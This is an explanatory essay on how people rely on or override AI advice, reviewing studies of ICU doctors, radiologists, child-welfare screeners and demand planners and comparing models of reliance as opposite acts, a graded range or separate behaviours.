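# Relying on AI advice and overriding it: two opposites or one range

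## What relying on advice and overriding it mean

AI advice is a recommendation, prediction or score that an AI system or other algorithm gives to a person who makes the final decision. For example, an intensive care doctor may get a suggested drug dose, a judge may get an estimate of the chance that a defendant will reoffend, and a child welfare screener may get a risk score for a family. The record usually shows that the person either accepted the advice or overrode it.

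Some decisions don't fit that record well. Suppose a doctor is treating a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and plans to give 100 millilitres of fluid an hour. The system recommends 200, and the doctor reconsiders and gives 150. This looks like an override because the dose differs from the recommendation, but it seems just as fair to say that the doctor relied on the advice, because without it the patient would have received 100.

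In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues at Imperial College London gave 38 intensive care doctors six simulated cases each, with a mannequin as the patient and a member of the research team playing the nurse. For each case, the doctor set hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the AI's doses and set both again. The researchers had made up the AI's doses and deliberately made a third of them unsafe. The doctors changed at least one dose in 105 of the 228 trials (46%).

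The team measured these responses in two ways. They asked doctors, yes or no, whether they would stop the recommendation if it were about to go into the patient automatically. They also calculated how far each dose had moved towards the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, but how far they moved their doses did not differ significantly between the two. A doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous enough to block. Still, someone who saw only one of these results would get quite a different idea of how the doctors treated bad advice than someone who saw only the other.

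### The basic terms

Acceptance is a final decision that matches the advice, whether the advice changed the person's mind or the person would have made the same decision anyway. An override is a final decision that differs from a recommendation the person has seen, so a doctor who never opened the recommendation has not overridden it.

Reliance means letting AI advice shape one's decision, wholly or in part. Giving the dose of 150 is partial reliance, and so is taking the recommended fluid dose while ignoring the recommended noradrenaline. Conditional reliance means following advice only in some circumstances, such as when one feels unsure. By these definitions, the doctor who gives 150 has both overridden the advice and partly relied on it. Researchers dispute whether this overlap is a quirk of wording or a fact about how people use advice.

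Over-reliance is following advice that one should have rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that one should have followed. Appropriate reliance avoids both. The difficulty is in deciding when one should follow advice, which researchers have not settled.

The simplest way to define reliance is by whether the advice turned out to be correct. Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of AI Reliance*, describe a common usage in which people over-rely when they follow incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, also consider whether the advice was correct, but count only cases where the person's own first decision differed from it. If a doctor reads a scan as clear, receives advice that agrees, keeps that reading and turns out to be wrong, the common usage counts this as over-reliance.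 Schemmer and colleagues don't count it as any kind of reliance outcome, because the advice only confirmed what the doctor already thought. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten followed the common usage, ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, and two sorted outcomes by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision.

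Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, would judge reliance by expected payoff, comparing what people did with what a rational person would have done with the information available at the time. They object to judging by hindsight because it produces a contradiction. People working with an AI system often do better than people alone but worse than the system alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet when researchers examine the same experiments case by case, most of the loss turns out to come from people accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that they follow it too much. By the expected-payoff standard, following a system that is usually better than oneself is not a mistake just because the system was wrong, unless something in the case indicated the error.

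Hindsight is easier to apply, which probably explains its popularity. An experimenter who knows the right answers only has to count mistakes. But hindsight only works when the right answers are known. In the sepsis cases they weren't, because nobody knows the best dose of fluid or noradrenaline for a given patient, so the Imperial team had to rely on specialists to say which recommendations were unsafe.

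### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Most of the field now distinguishes trust from reliance, although people often use the words interchangeably. The distinction comes from *Trust in automation*, a review of research on automation by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Reliance is what the person then does. Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. For example, an operator can trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but run out of time to switch it on.

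People can also rely on advice they do not trust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Eckhardt and colleagues imagine a judge who distrusts a reoffending score after a bad experience with it but still bases the sentence on it, either because there is no alternative or to pass on some of the responsibility.

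There is some evidence among doctors of a gap between attitudes to AI and reliance on it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors about their enthusiasm for AI and then had them prescribe for sepsis patients with its help. More enthusiastic doctors did not prescribe significantly closer to the AI's doses (the correlations were about −0.08 for fluid and −0.07 for the blood pressure drug). Doctors who rated the AI's explanations as useful did not follow the explained recommendations more closely either. The questions about enthusiasm concerned AI in general rather than this system, so the study is weak evidence about trust in the narrow sense, but it is a good reason not to infer reliance from a questionnaire.

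Lee and See wrote about reliance as if people switched automation on or off, but briefly acknowledged that it is "often a more graded process". They explained that this simplification made it easier to discuss misuse and disuse, their terms for relying on automation inappropriately and for rejecting what it can do.

### Experiments with a first answer, and settings without one

To tell whether advice changed someone's answer, we need to know their answer before they saw the advice. The standard method is the judge-advisor experiment, which Eckhardt and colleagues trace back to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). The "judge", the person who makes the decision, answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first.

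With all three answers, rather than only a record of acceptances, a researcher can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved toward the advice as a share of the distance between their first answer and the advice. The researcher can also exclude cases where the person and the advisor agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues argue that when all three answers are the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

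The method developed in research on advice between people. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and found that about 82% used laboratory experiments. In a typical experiment, students or other laypeople estimate a quantity, see an anonymous stranger's estimate whether they want it or not, and revise their own, all within minutes. The field studies instead involve managers and chief executives, who usually know their advisors and may take months to decide. Researchers mostly ask them afterwards whose advice they sought.

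AI research has largely adopted the laboratory version. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded a first answer before showing the advice, while four showed the advice from the start (some papers did both). Twenty of the 22 used people with no special expertise in the task. So much of what researchers know about reliance on AI concerns laypeople who had to answer before they saw the advice.

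A professional may never have to give an answer before seeing the advice. If a risk score is already on the screen when the screener opens the file, there is no first answer, and the screener could not honestly reconstruct one later. Researchers can still study such settings, but they have to compare groups, as Nagendran and colleagues did in the experiment described above. Each doctor prescribed for 16 patients on a computer, sometimes seeing the AI's dose from the start and sometimes seeing only the patient's details. For the same patients, the fluid doses that doctors chose with the AI's suggestion differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those chosen without it. This is decent evidence that the advice influenced the group, but it doesn't show whether the advice changed any single prescription, because a doctor who gave exactly the recommended dose might have chosen it anyway.

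Giving a first answer before seeing advice seems to affect how people use the advice. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies comparing people who formed their own judgment before getting advice with people who saw the advice first. Those who saw it first tended to move their estimates away from it, and fewer of their estimates landed close to it. They were also more inclined to find fault with the advice and to look for other clues. According to *Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the same research, people who judged first ended up more accurate, though both orders led to better accuracy than having no advice.

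Rader and colleagues found this push away from advice when the advice was representative, meaning close to the middle of people's estimates, and it may not occur with other kinds of advice. Even so, asking for a first answer can change the behaviour the researcher wants to measure. A figure from a judge-advisor experiment may not apply to an office where people see the score before giving their own answer.

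### The act, the influence and the policy

Much of the confusion about reliance comes from using one word for three things.

The first meaning is the recorded act, that is, whether the final decision matched the advice. Hospitals, courts and experimenters can all count matches, and Eckhardt and colleagues note that many papers simply report the percentage of decisions that agree with the AI. The count needs a rule for what qualifies as a match. For example, a dose of 195 when the AI recommended 200 would be an override only under a very strict rule.

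Influence is any change that advice makes to a person's judgment, confidence or reasoning, and it can occur without changing what the person does. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) separates a person's single best guess from the range of outcomes that the person considers likely. Advice can change the range without changing the guess. For example, a doctor might keep the planned dose but feel surer of it. In a clearer example, from the Imperial simulation, doctors asked for a senior colleague's opinion 40% of the time before seeing any recommendation and 57% of the time after seeing an unsafe one. Most of them would have stopped the unsafe advice, so judging by a log of overrides, it would seem to have had no effect, although it led some of them to seek help.

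A policy is the pattern a person follows over many cases, so a single decision can't reveal it. Guo and colleagues define reliance at this level, as the probability that someone goes with the AI when the two disagree. That probability doesn't show in which cases the person follows the AI, which a hospital would want to know. For example, two nurses might each follow a system in half of their disagreements with it, one when the patient's condition is unfamiliar and the other when the ward is busy.

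Whether the doctor who gave 150 millilitres relied on the advice therefore depends on whether we mean the act, the influence or the policy. The act was an override. The advice still had considerable influence, since the doctor moved the dose halfway to the advised amount. We know almost nothing about the doctor's policy from one patient.

The disagreement depends on what reliance means, and authors do not always say which meaning they intend. If reliance is the recorded act, acceptance and override exclude each other by definition, and an experiment can add little beyond where to draw the line. If reliance is influence, it is an empirical question whether advice affects people's thinking by degrees and whether it still affects those who end up rejecting it. If reliance is a policy, the question is whether people who readily follow good advice are also worse at rejecting bad advice, or whether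 the two tendencies are largely unrelated. Someone could consistently hold that acceptance and override are opposite acts and that advice influences people by degrees.

Three views have formed around these questions.

One view is that accepting AI advice and overriding it are opposites. When the person and the system disagree, the person either follows the advice or keeps their own judgment, and reliance is how often they follow the advice.

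Another view is that relying on advice and overriding it are two ends of a single range. A decision can fall anywhere between ignoring the advice and adopting it completely, and the more closely it follows the advice, the greater the reliance.

The remaining view is that following good advice and rejecting bad advice are separate behaviours, and either can change without the other. Describing someone's reliance then takes at least two numbers.

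## The view that accepting and overriding are opposites

A child welfare screener who takes a call about a family either sends an investigator or doesn't. If the system recommends a visit that the screener thinks is unnecessary, the screener can hesitate or reread the file, but by the end of the call the decision either matches the recommendation or departs from it.

Many decisions have two options. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) give the examples of granting or denying a loan, hiring or rejecting an applicant, and releasing or detaining a defendant. They focus on such decisions because researchers study them most often, and they define reliance as the behaviour of following or overriding recommendations.

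Responsibility is another reason to treat accepting and overriding as opposites. In the setting Schoeffer and colleagues describe, the person can always override the AI and answers for the result. Raees and Papangelis found the same assumption in all three approaches to appropriate reliance that they reviewed. If a child comes to harm after the screener closed the case, people will want to know what the screener decided and what the system had recommended. Explaining how much the score influenced the screener won't help much. The screener may have weighed the score or set their own judgment aside for it, and may have found it hard to override, but they still answer for one decision.

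There is also a purely logical argument for this view. If a question has only two possible answers and the person and the AI give different ones, no third answer is left, so rejecting either answer means choosing the other.

### A choice between two recommendations

Guo and colleagues base their definition of reliance on this choice. In their setup, a human and an AI each recommend an answer, and a decision-maker sees both and picks one. The decision-maker can be the same person as the human recommender, in which case the human recommendation is the answer they gave before seeing the AI's. Whatever the original task, the decision-maker has two options, "human" or "AI", and receives the payoff from the one they choose.

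The reliance level is the probability of choosing the AI when there is a real choice:

reliance level = Pr[action = AI's recommendation, given that the two recommendations differ]

Cases where the two agree drop out, because nobody can choose between identical recommendations.

Suppose a screener handles 100 calls and agrees with the system from the start on 80 of them. Of the 20 disagreements, the screener resolves 15 in the system's favour and five in their own, so the reliance level is 15/20, or 0.75. The office's log, however, shows 95 acceptances and five overrides. That looks like near-total deference, although the screener overrode the system in a quarter of their disagreements. Another screener might also override five times in 100 calls but initially disagree with the system only six times. This screener's reliance level is 1/6, or about 0.17, but a manager with only the log could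 not tell the two screeners apart.

A reliance level of 0.75 could be too high or too low. Guo and colleagues use their rational decision-maker as the standard and divide people's losses relative to it into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose the system was right in 12 of the first screener's 20 disagreements, the screener was right in the other eight, and the files contained enough information to tell which were which. A rational decision-maker would get all 20 right by following the system in 12 of them, a reliance level of 0.6. If forced to follow the system 15 times, the same decision-maker would follow it in the 12 cases where it was right and three where it was wrong, and get 17 right. Suppose the screener actually followed it in nine cases where it was right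 and six where it was wrong. The screener would then get 11 right, one fewer than by always following the system. Of the nine errors, three come from following the system too often and six from following it in the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They followed the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance only a little. Their performance suffered much more because they chose the wrong questions on which to follow it. So a person may have two options, following the AI or overriding it, but how often they follow it can't alone explain how well they choose.

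### How overriding limits accuracy

Schoeffer and colleagues consider a setting where the person sees the advice from the start, so there is no first answer to compare it with. They measure adherence, the share of all recommendations that the person follows. For the first screener above, adherence is 95% and the reliance level is 75%, because adherence includes the 80 cases where the screener and the AI already agreed.

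Adherence sets limits on accuracy without determining it. When there are two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces a correct decision, and overriding a correct one always produces a mistake. It follows that

final accuracy = AI's accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides

with everything measured as a percentage of all cases. Suppose the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases and the person overrides 30 recommendations. The result depends on which 30.

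| Recommendations overridden | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 wrong ones | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100% |
| 30 at random (expected result) | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 58% |
| 30 correct ones | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40% |

Schoeffer and colleagues also use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" to describe rates. A person over-relies by following a larger share of recommendations than the AI gets right, and under-relies by following a smaller share. By that usage, nobody in the table over-relies or under-relies, not even the person who is right only 40% of the time. A perfect score requires following the same share of recommendations as the AI gets right, but following that share comes nowhere near guaranteeing one.

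Too many overrides can make it impossible to improve on the AI. An AI that is right in 90 of 100 cases can be corrected in only ten. Someone who overrides more than 20 of its recommendations must be overriding more correct ones than wrong ones, and will do worse than the AI alone. Accepting recommendations has no matching limit, since a person who follows 99 and overrides one can still do better than the AI if that one was wrong.

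Beating the AI doesn't prove good judgment either, at least in small samples. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right in seven of ten cases, a person who overrides three of them at random has about an 18% chance of doing better than the AI.

People often override correct recommendations. Schoeffer and colleagues applied their scheme to an earlier experiment on AI explanations, in which one group of participants followed 85.9% of the recommendations. This group overrode correct advice in 10.0% of all cases and wrong advice in 4.1%, and was about six percentage points less accurate than the AI alone.

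In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people assess used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. They showed some participants two separate conclusions from the system, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, people who could see this followed the system more often, although the system was no more likely to be right. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions. The display made people override the system less often but did not help them choose which recommendations to override.

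### Judging by outcome or by strategy

In these calculations, an override is correct if the advice turned out to be wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and give two objections to it. One is that nobody can apply the standard until the outcome is known. They also ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment went badly.

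Their other objection is that outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose an AI recommends approving two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By the outcome standard, the bank officer should have accepted the advice in the first case and rejected it in the second, although nothing distinguished the two applications.

Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, in which a person accepts advice when they expect the AI to do better than they would and rejects it otherwise. For example, an unsure person who has been right 60% of the time should follow an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time. Guo and colleagues call this distinction the closest precedent for their own work, in which they give a way to calculate the best strategy.

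A strategy for deciding when to accept or override an AI's advice can use more or less information. Someone who knows only the AI's past record can do no better than always follow whichever is usually more accurate, the AI or their own judgment. Knowing the details of a case lets them be more selective. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who normally leave the camera on automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. The recommendation itself can also help. If an AI rarely raises false alarms, a person can accept its positive findings and check only the negative ones. All of these strategies depend on knowing roughly how accurate the person and the AI are, and Fok and Weld warn that performance may fall if people misjudge this.

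Strategy-graded reliance is the better standard for judging people because it doesn't count bad luck against them. But it still treats accepting and overriding as opposites. Under both standards, a person either accepts or rejects each recommendation, and the standards differ only in how they judge whether that choice was right.

### Two-valued acts and graded rates

A person's reliance on AI can vary by degrees even if each decision has only two possible outcomes. Each of the screener's 20 disagreements ended in acceptance or override, but the reliance level could have been anywhere from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Someone can therefore hold that acceptance and override are opposite acts and also that some people rely on AI more than others. Because the view allows for different reliance rates, they are not evidence against it. To challenge the view, one has to find something between acceptance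 and override within a single decision.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction and did both again. Suppose a participant predicts "yes" with a confidence of 6, sees the AI predict "no", and sticks with "yes" at a confidence of 3. The participant has overridden the advice, but it has still removed much of their certainty.

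An experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, suggests that people don't reach a yes-or-no answer by simply applying a threshold to their graded opinion. Participants estimated the probability that a defendant would be rearrested and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. Their yes-or-no answers did not follow from their probabilities by any consistent rule. When Guo and colleagues scored both answers on the same scale, people did better with the probabilities.

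Defenders of the view can reply that a defendant is bound by the ruling however confident the judge is in it. That is a good reply for assigning responsibility or counting errors. It is weaker for understanding how people respond to advice, because a person whose confidence has fallen from 6 to 3 seems more likely to accept the advice next time, and we can't see that from a record of their acts.

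The reliance level also leaves out overrides that begin with the person and the AI in agreement. Raees and Papangelis set out every combination of right and wrong for the first answer, the advice and the final answer. In two of the eight combinations, the person and the AI start out both right or both wrong, and the person then changes their mind. For example, a loan officer might plan to approve an application, see the AI recommend approval because of the applicant's income, notice that the income figure is a typing error, and refuse the loan. This is an override on any ordinary definition, and the advice helped to cause it, even though the officer and the AI agreed at first. Such cases may be rare, but they show that overriding the AI is different from preferring one's own first answer, even when there are only two options.

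### When there are more than two answers

If a question has only two possible answers, overriding the AI's recommendation means choosing the other one, but if it has more, an override only rules out the recommended answer, just as "not north" doesn't mean "south". Accepting and overriding still exclude each other in that case, but "opposites" describes them less well.

The LSAT questions had four options, so someone could first pick A, see the AI recommend B and finally settle on C, rejecting both the AI's answer and their own. The reliance level can record that they did not follow the AI, but the choice between "human" and "AI" does not include switching to a third answer.

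With more than two options, overriding a wrong recommendation also no longer guarantees a correct answer. In the earlier example, a person who overrode exactly the 30 wrong recommendations scored 100%. With four options, each of those overrides leaves three answers, only one of them correct, and a person who guessed among them would score 80% on average. Schoeffer and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their categories would need adjusting for such tasks.

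Fok and Weld extend this argument with an image-classification task that has 1,000 possible labels. Avery is right 80% of the time alone, Blake 50%, and the AI only 10%, but its explanations let both people see when it is right. Each accepts the AI's correct labels and otherwise works out the answer alone, which makes Avery 82% accurate and Blake 55%. Judged by outcome, both rely on the AI almost perfectly, because Blake's rejection of a wrong label counts as correct reliance even when Blake then picks another wrong one.

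Medical decisions can have many options too, and some departures from advice are closer to it than others. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) divides clinicians' choices into the plan that the AI mentioned, plans adjacent to it, and all other plans. In one part of the study, the AI named a plan to avoid. When this advice was poor because the plan was a good one, clinicians chose that plan 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for clinicians working without AI. Clinicians could accept the advice in many ways, since any other plan followed it. Their choice among those plans also mattered, because when the advice was poor, the odds of being the best choice were almost three times as high for adjacent plans as for more distant ones.

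The view fits quantities least well. Guo and colleagues concede that their two-way choice may not work for numerical answers, because people are likely to settle on a number that is neither their own first answer nor the AI's. The doctor who planned 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, saw a recommendation of 200 and gave 150 settled on such a number. Under the reliance level, this doctor counts the same as one who ignored the advice and gave 100.

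## The view that they are two ends of one range

If reliance is a range, the record should show that the doctor who gave 150 millilitres moved halfway towards the advice. This view suits research on estimates, because an estimate can move by any amount. It can also cover yes-or-no decisions, if the range is how strongly the person believes something and the decision depends on whether that belief passes some threshold.

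### How far people move towards advice

In judge-advisor experiments with numerical answers, researchers usually measure reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, sees an advisor's estimate of 140 and settles on 110. The two estimates differ by 40 and the person moved 10 toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. Their final answer is an average in which their own guess counts for three quarters and the advice for one quarter.

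The formula can give weights below 0 or above 1. A final answer of 150 overshoots the advice and gives a weight of 1.25, while a final answer of 90 moves away from the advice and gives −0.25. Researchers can keep such values, cut them off at 0 and 1, or leave them out, and the average depends on which they do. If they ignore the direction of movement, 90 and 110 both give 0.25, although only 110 is a move towards the advice.

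When the advice equals the first guess, the formula divides by zero, so there is no weight to report. Advice close to the first guess can give absurd weights. For example, someone who first guesses 100, is advised 102 and ends at 110 gets a weight of 5. Losing the cases of exact agreement matters because someone who hears their own number from an independent advisor has good reason to be surer of it.

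*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 129 datasets, covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality (such as a novice), 37% when it was neutral (such as a fellow participant), and 48% when it suggested high quality (such as an expert). The advisor's description was the only factor that independently predicted how far people moved overall, and age, gender and culture made no difference. The definition of advice included estimates from algorithms as well as from people, so these figures are not specific to AI.

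The averages fit the view well. If a better description moves people somewhat further toward the advice, reliance seems to be a matter of degree. But an average weight of 0.37 could mean that everyone moved about a third of the way, or that 37 people in 100 adopted the advice and the rest ignored it, and individual weights do often cluster at 0 and 1.

There is also a mathematical argument for treating the middle of the range as more than indecision. When two estimates are independent and neither is biased, the most accurate combination is usually a weighted average. The best weight on the advice is

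own error variance / (own error variance + advisor's error variance)

where error variance is the average squared error. If the two people are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, which is why Bailey and colleagues regard the usual figure of around 30% as too low. One explanation for it is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the advisor's. If a person's error variance is three times the advisor's, the best weight is 0.75. It reaches 0 or 1 only if one of the two makes no errors or is hopelessly inaccurate.

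When people estimate a quantity, ignoring advice and adopting it exactly are usually both mistakes. The best response is usually a weighted average of their own estimate and the advice, and counting only how often people ignore or adopt advice would miss this. But people have to guess how accurate they and their advisors are, and a badly chosen weight can give a less accurate estimate than a simple average.

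### How a graded belief produces a yes-or-no decision

On this view, advice shifts a screener's belief that a child is in danger by degrees. The screener must still either send an investigator or not, so the decision changes only if the belief crosses a threshold.

Suppose doctors treat a disease when they think it is more than 50% likely, and a positive result from an AI multiplies the odds of disease by 8. The odds are the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that the patient doesn't. If a doctor initially thinks the disease is 30% likely, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The AI's result raises them to about 3.43, a probability of 77%, so the doctor treats the patient. For a doctor who starts at 5%, the same result raises the odds from about 0.05 to 0.42, a probability of 30%, so the doctor doesn't treat.

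The first doctor accepted the advice and the second overrode it, but both gave it the same weight as evidence and differed only in their initial estimates. With these numbers, a doctor will accept a positive result if their initial estimate is above about 11% and override it otherwise.

People can also give evidence less than its full weight. At half weight, the odds in this example rise by a factor of about 2.8 (the square root of 8), and at quarter weight by about 1.7.

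| Probability before the advice | After, at full weight | After, at half weight | After, at quarter weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 13% | 8% |
| 15% | 59% | 33% | 23% |
| 30% | 77% | 55% | 42% |

Only three of the nine combinations raise the doctor's estimate above 50%. In the other six, the doctor overrides the AI, but the advice still raises the estimate every time, in one case from 30% to 42%.

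Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, set out a general version of this model for radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Their equation for belief is

log odds after the advice = b × (AI's evidence) + d × (log odds before the advice)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its result should multiply the odds. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1. Someone who ignores the AI has b equal to 0, and the values of b between 0 and 1 form the range.

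A person should act when the odds of disease exceed the threshold, which is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is odds of 1, or a probability of 50%. Agarwal and colleagues inferred from radiologists' decisions that the median radiologist treats a false alarm as half as harmful as a missed case. That puts the threshold at odds of one half, or a probability of 33%, and the doctor in the middle of the table would then be almost exactly at the threshold.

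One doctor can therefore accept more positive results than another without giving them more weight. The first doctor may see sicker patients or worry more about missing a case. A doctor with a low threshold for treatment will also be less ready to follow the AI when it advises against treating. To infer from a log of decisions how much weight a doctor gives the AI, a researcher would need to know what the doctor believed about each patient beforehand and how bad the doctor considered each kind of mistake.

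Decisions may be less consistent than the model implies, as the mismatch between probabilities and yes-or-no answers in the rearrest experiment suggests. Agarwal and colleagues partly allow for this by adding a random term to the threshold. That is reasonable for estimating the costs, but it means that a radiologist's stated probability doesn't fully determine what they will recommend.

### Forecasters who change the software's numbers

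Some professionals routinely adjust advice by degrees. In many companies, software forecasts demand for each product, and planners change the forecasts they think are wrong. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies with actual demand. In three companies, the planners' changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy.

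*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the working paper behind that article, reports that three manufacturers (of drugs, food and household products) changed between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts. A retailer changed 14% of its weekly forecasts for one group of products and 8% for another. At the manufacturers, the median upward change was 20% and the median downward change was 14%.

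Larger changes were more often in the right direction. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast by more than the median, demand turned out higher than the software's forecast 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases. Larger reductions were in the right direction 79% of the time, compared with 63% for smaller ones. The researchers used the size of a change as a rough sign of how reliable the planner thought the information behind it was. If that is correct, planners depart from the software by degrees, going further when they have better grounds.

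However, the size of a change is not a weight of advice, because planners give no first answer before they see the software's forecast. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 600 and the planner enters 650. If the planner had privately expected 700, they moved halfway to the software's number, and the weight is 0.5. If they had expected 650 all along, the weight is 0, but the company's records would be the same.

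The planners' motives also differed. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) describe interviews and review meetings at the same companies. They suspected that planners made some tiny changes just to show they were doing their job, and others to hedge when they had unreliable information about a coming event. A consultant told them that people in meetings tended to change more of the forecasts they discussed early, then got tired and accepted the rest. Large changes took some courage, because senior managers might notice if they went wrong, so planners probably made them only for good reasons.

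The retailer's planners were often forecasting something different from the software. If it forecast demand of 500 units, they might enter 550 to have enough stock for all but the most extreme demand. They could agree that 500 was the most likely figure and still appear to override it. Their upward changes raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%, but it would be unfair to hold much of that increase against them, since they weren't trying to predict actual sales.

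Unchanged forecasts are hard to interpret too. The retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts a week, or about 6,500 each. They can't have considered most of the forecasts individually, so leaving one unchanged often wasn't a decision to rely on it.

More recent work gives similar results for AI forecasts. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examines 30 million forecasts of daily sales at a large European retailer. Planners commonly made large increases to the AI's forecasts, but these were often inaccurate. Large reductions were rarer and generally more accurate. According to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from Hoberg's university, KLU, planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and improved only half of those. They tended to overcompensate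 for weather and discounts that the AI had already taken into account.

*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that people respond by degrees to the quality of advice. The researchers ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with AI. People made smaller changes to the forecasts as the algorithm became more accurate. They also reacted more strongly to errors when they thought the forecasts came from AI, even when the AI and the traditional model performed identically.

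The wider evidence is less favorable to planners. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. It found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. So the size of a change may reflect how strongly a planner felt, without showing that the planner had good reason to feel that way.

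### How much weight radiologists give an AI

Agarwal and colleagues measured belief more directly by asking for it. Their 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. For each possible abnormality, they used a slider to rate how likely it was to be present. Unless they had definitely ruled it out, they also said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the abnormalities have no definitive test.

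Two groups read the same X-rays both with and without the AI. One group of 33 radiologists read 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray so they would forget the earlier one. Their estimates moved towards the AI's probability when they could see it, but showed no sign of influence from its predictions in an earlier session. The other group, of 35, read 50 cases without the AI and then read them again with it.

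Across the whole experiment, seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%. The predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Their accuracy rose when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability and fell when it gave an intermediate one.

The researchers then estimated the weights in their equation, using the two groups that had read cases both ways. In the version that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and their own evidence most of its proper weight. With these weights, the earlier doctor, who thought disease 30% likely and saw a result that should multiply the odds by 8, would end at about 45% instead of 77%. If the doctor's threshold for treating were 50%,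 the doctor would override the AI and leave the patient untreated. At the median radiologist's threshold of 33%, the same change in belief would lead the doctor to accept the AI's advice and treat a patient who would otherwise have gone untreated.

These figures are averages, and radiologists differed in how much weight they gave the AI. About 48% of them did better with the AI on the two main types of abnormality. The slider may also have encouraged graded answers by making it easy to record small changes of mind that people might not otherwise have expressed.

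If the radiologists' only mistake had been to give the AI too little weight, it should still have helped them, because even too small a step towards the right conclusion is an improvement. Agarwal and colleagues think the harm came from a second mistake. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray, so they counted some of the same evidence twice. The planners who adjusted for a discount that the AI had already included made a related mistake.

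### Why one scale need not mean one process

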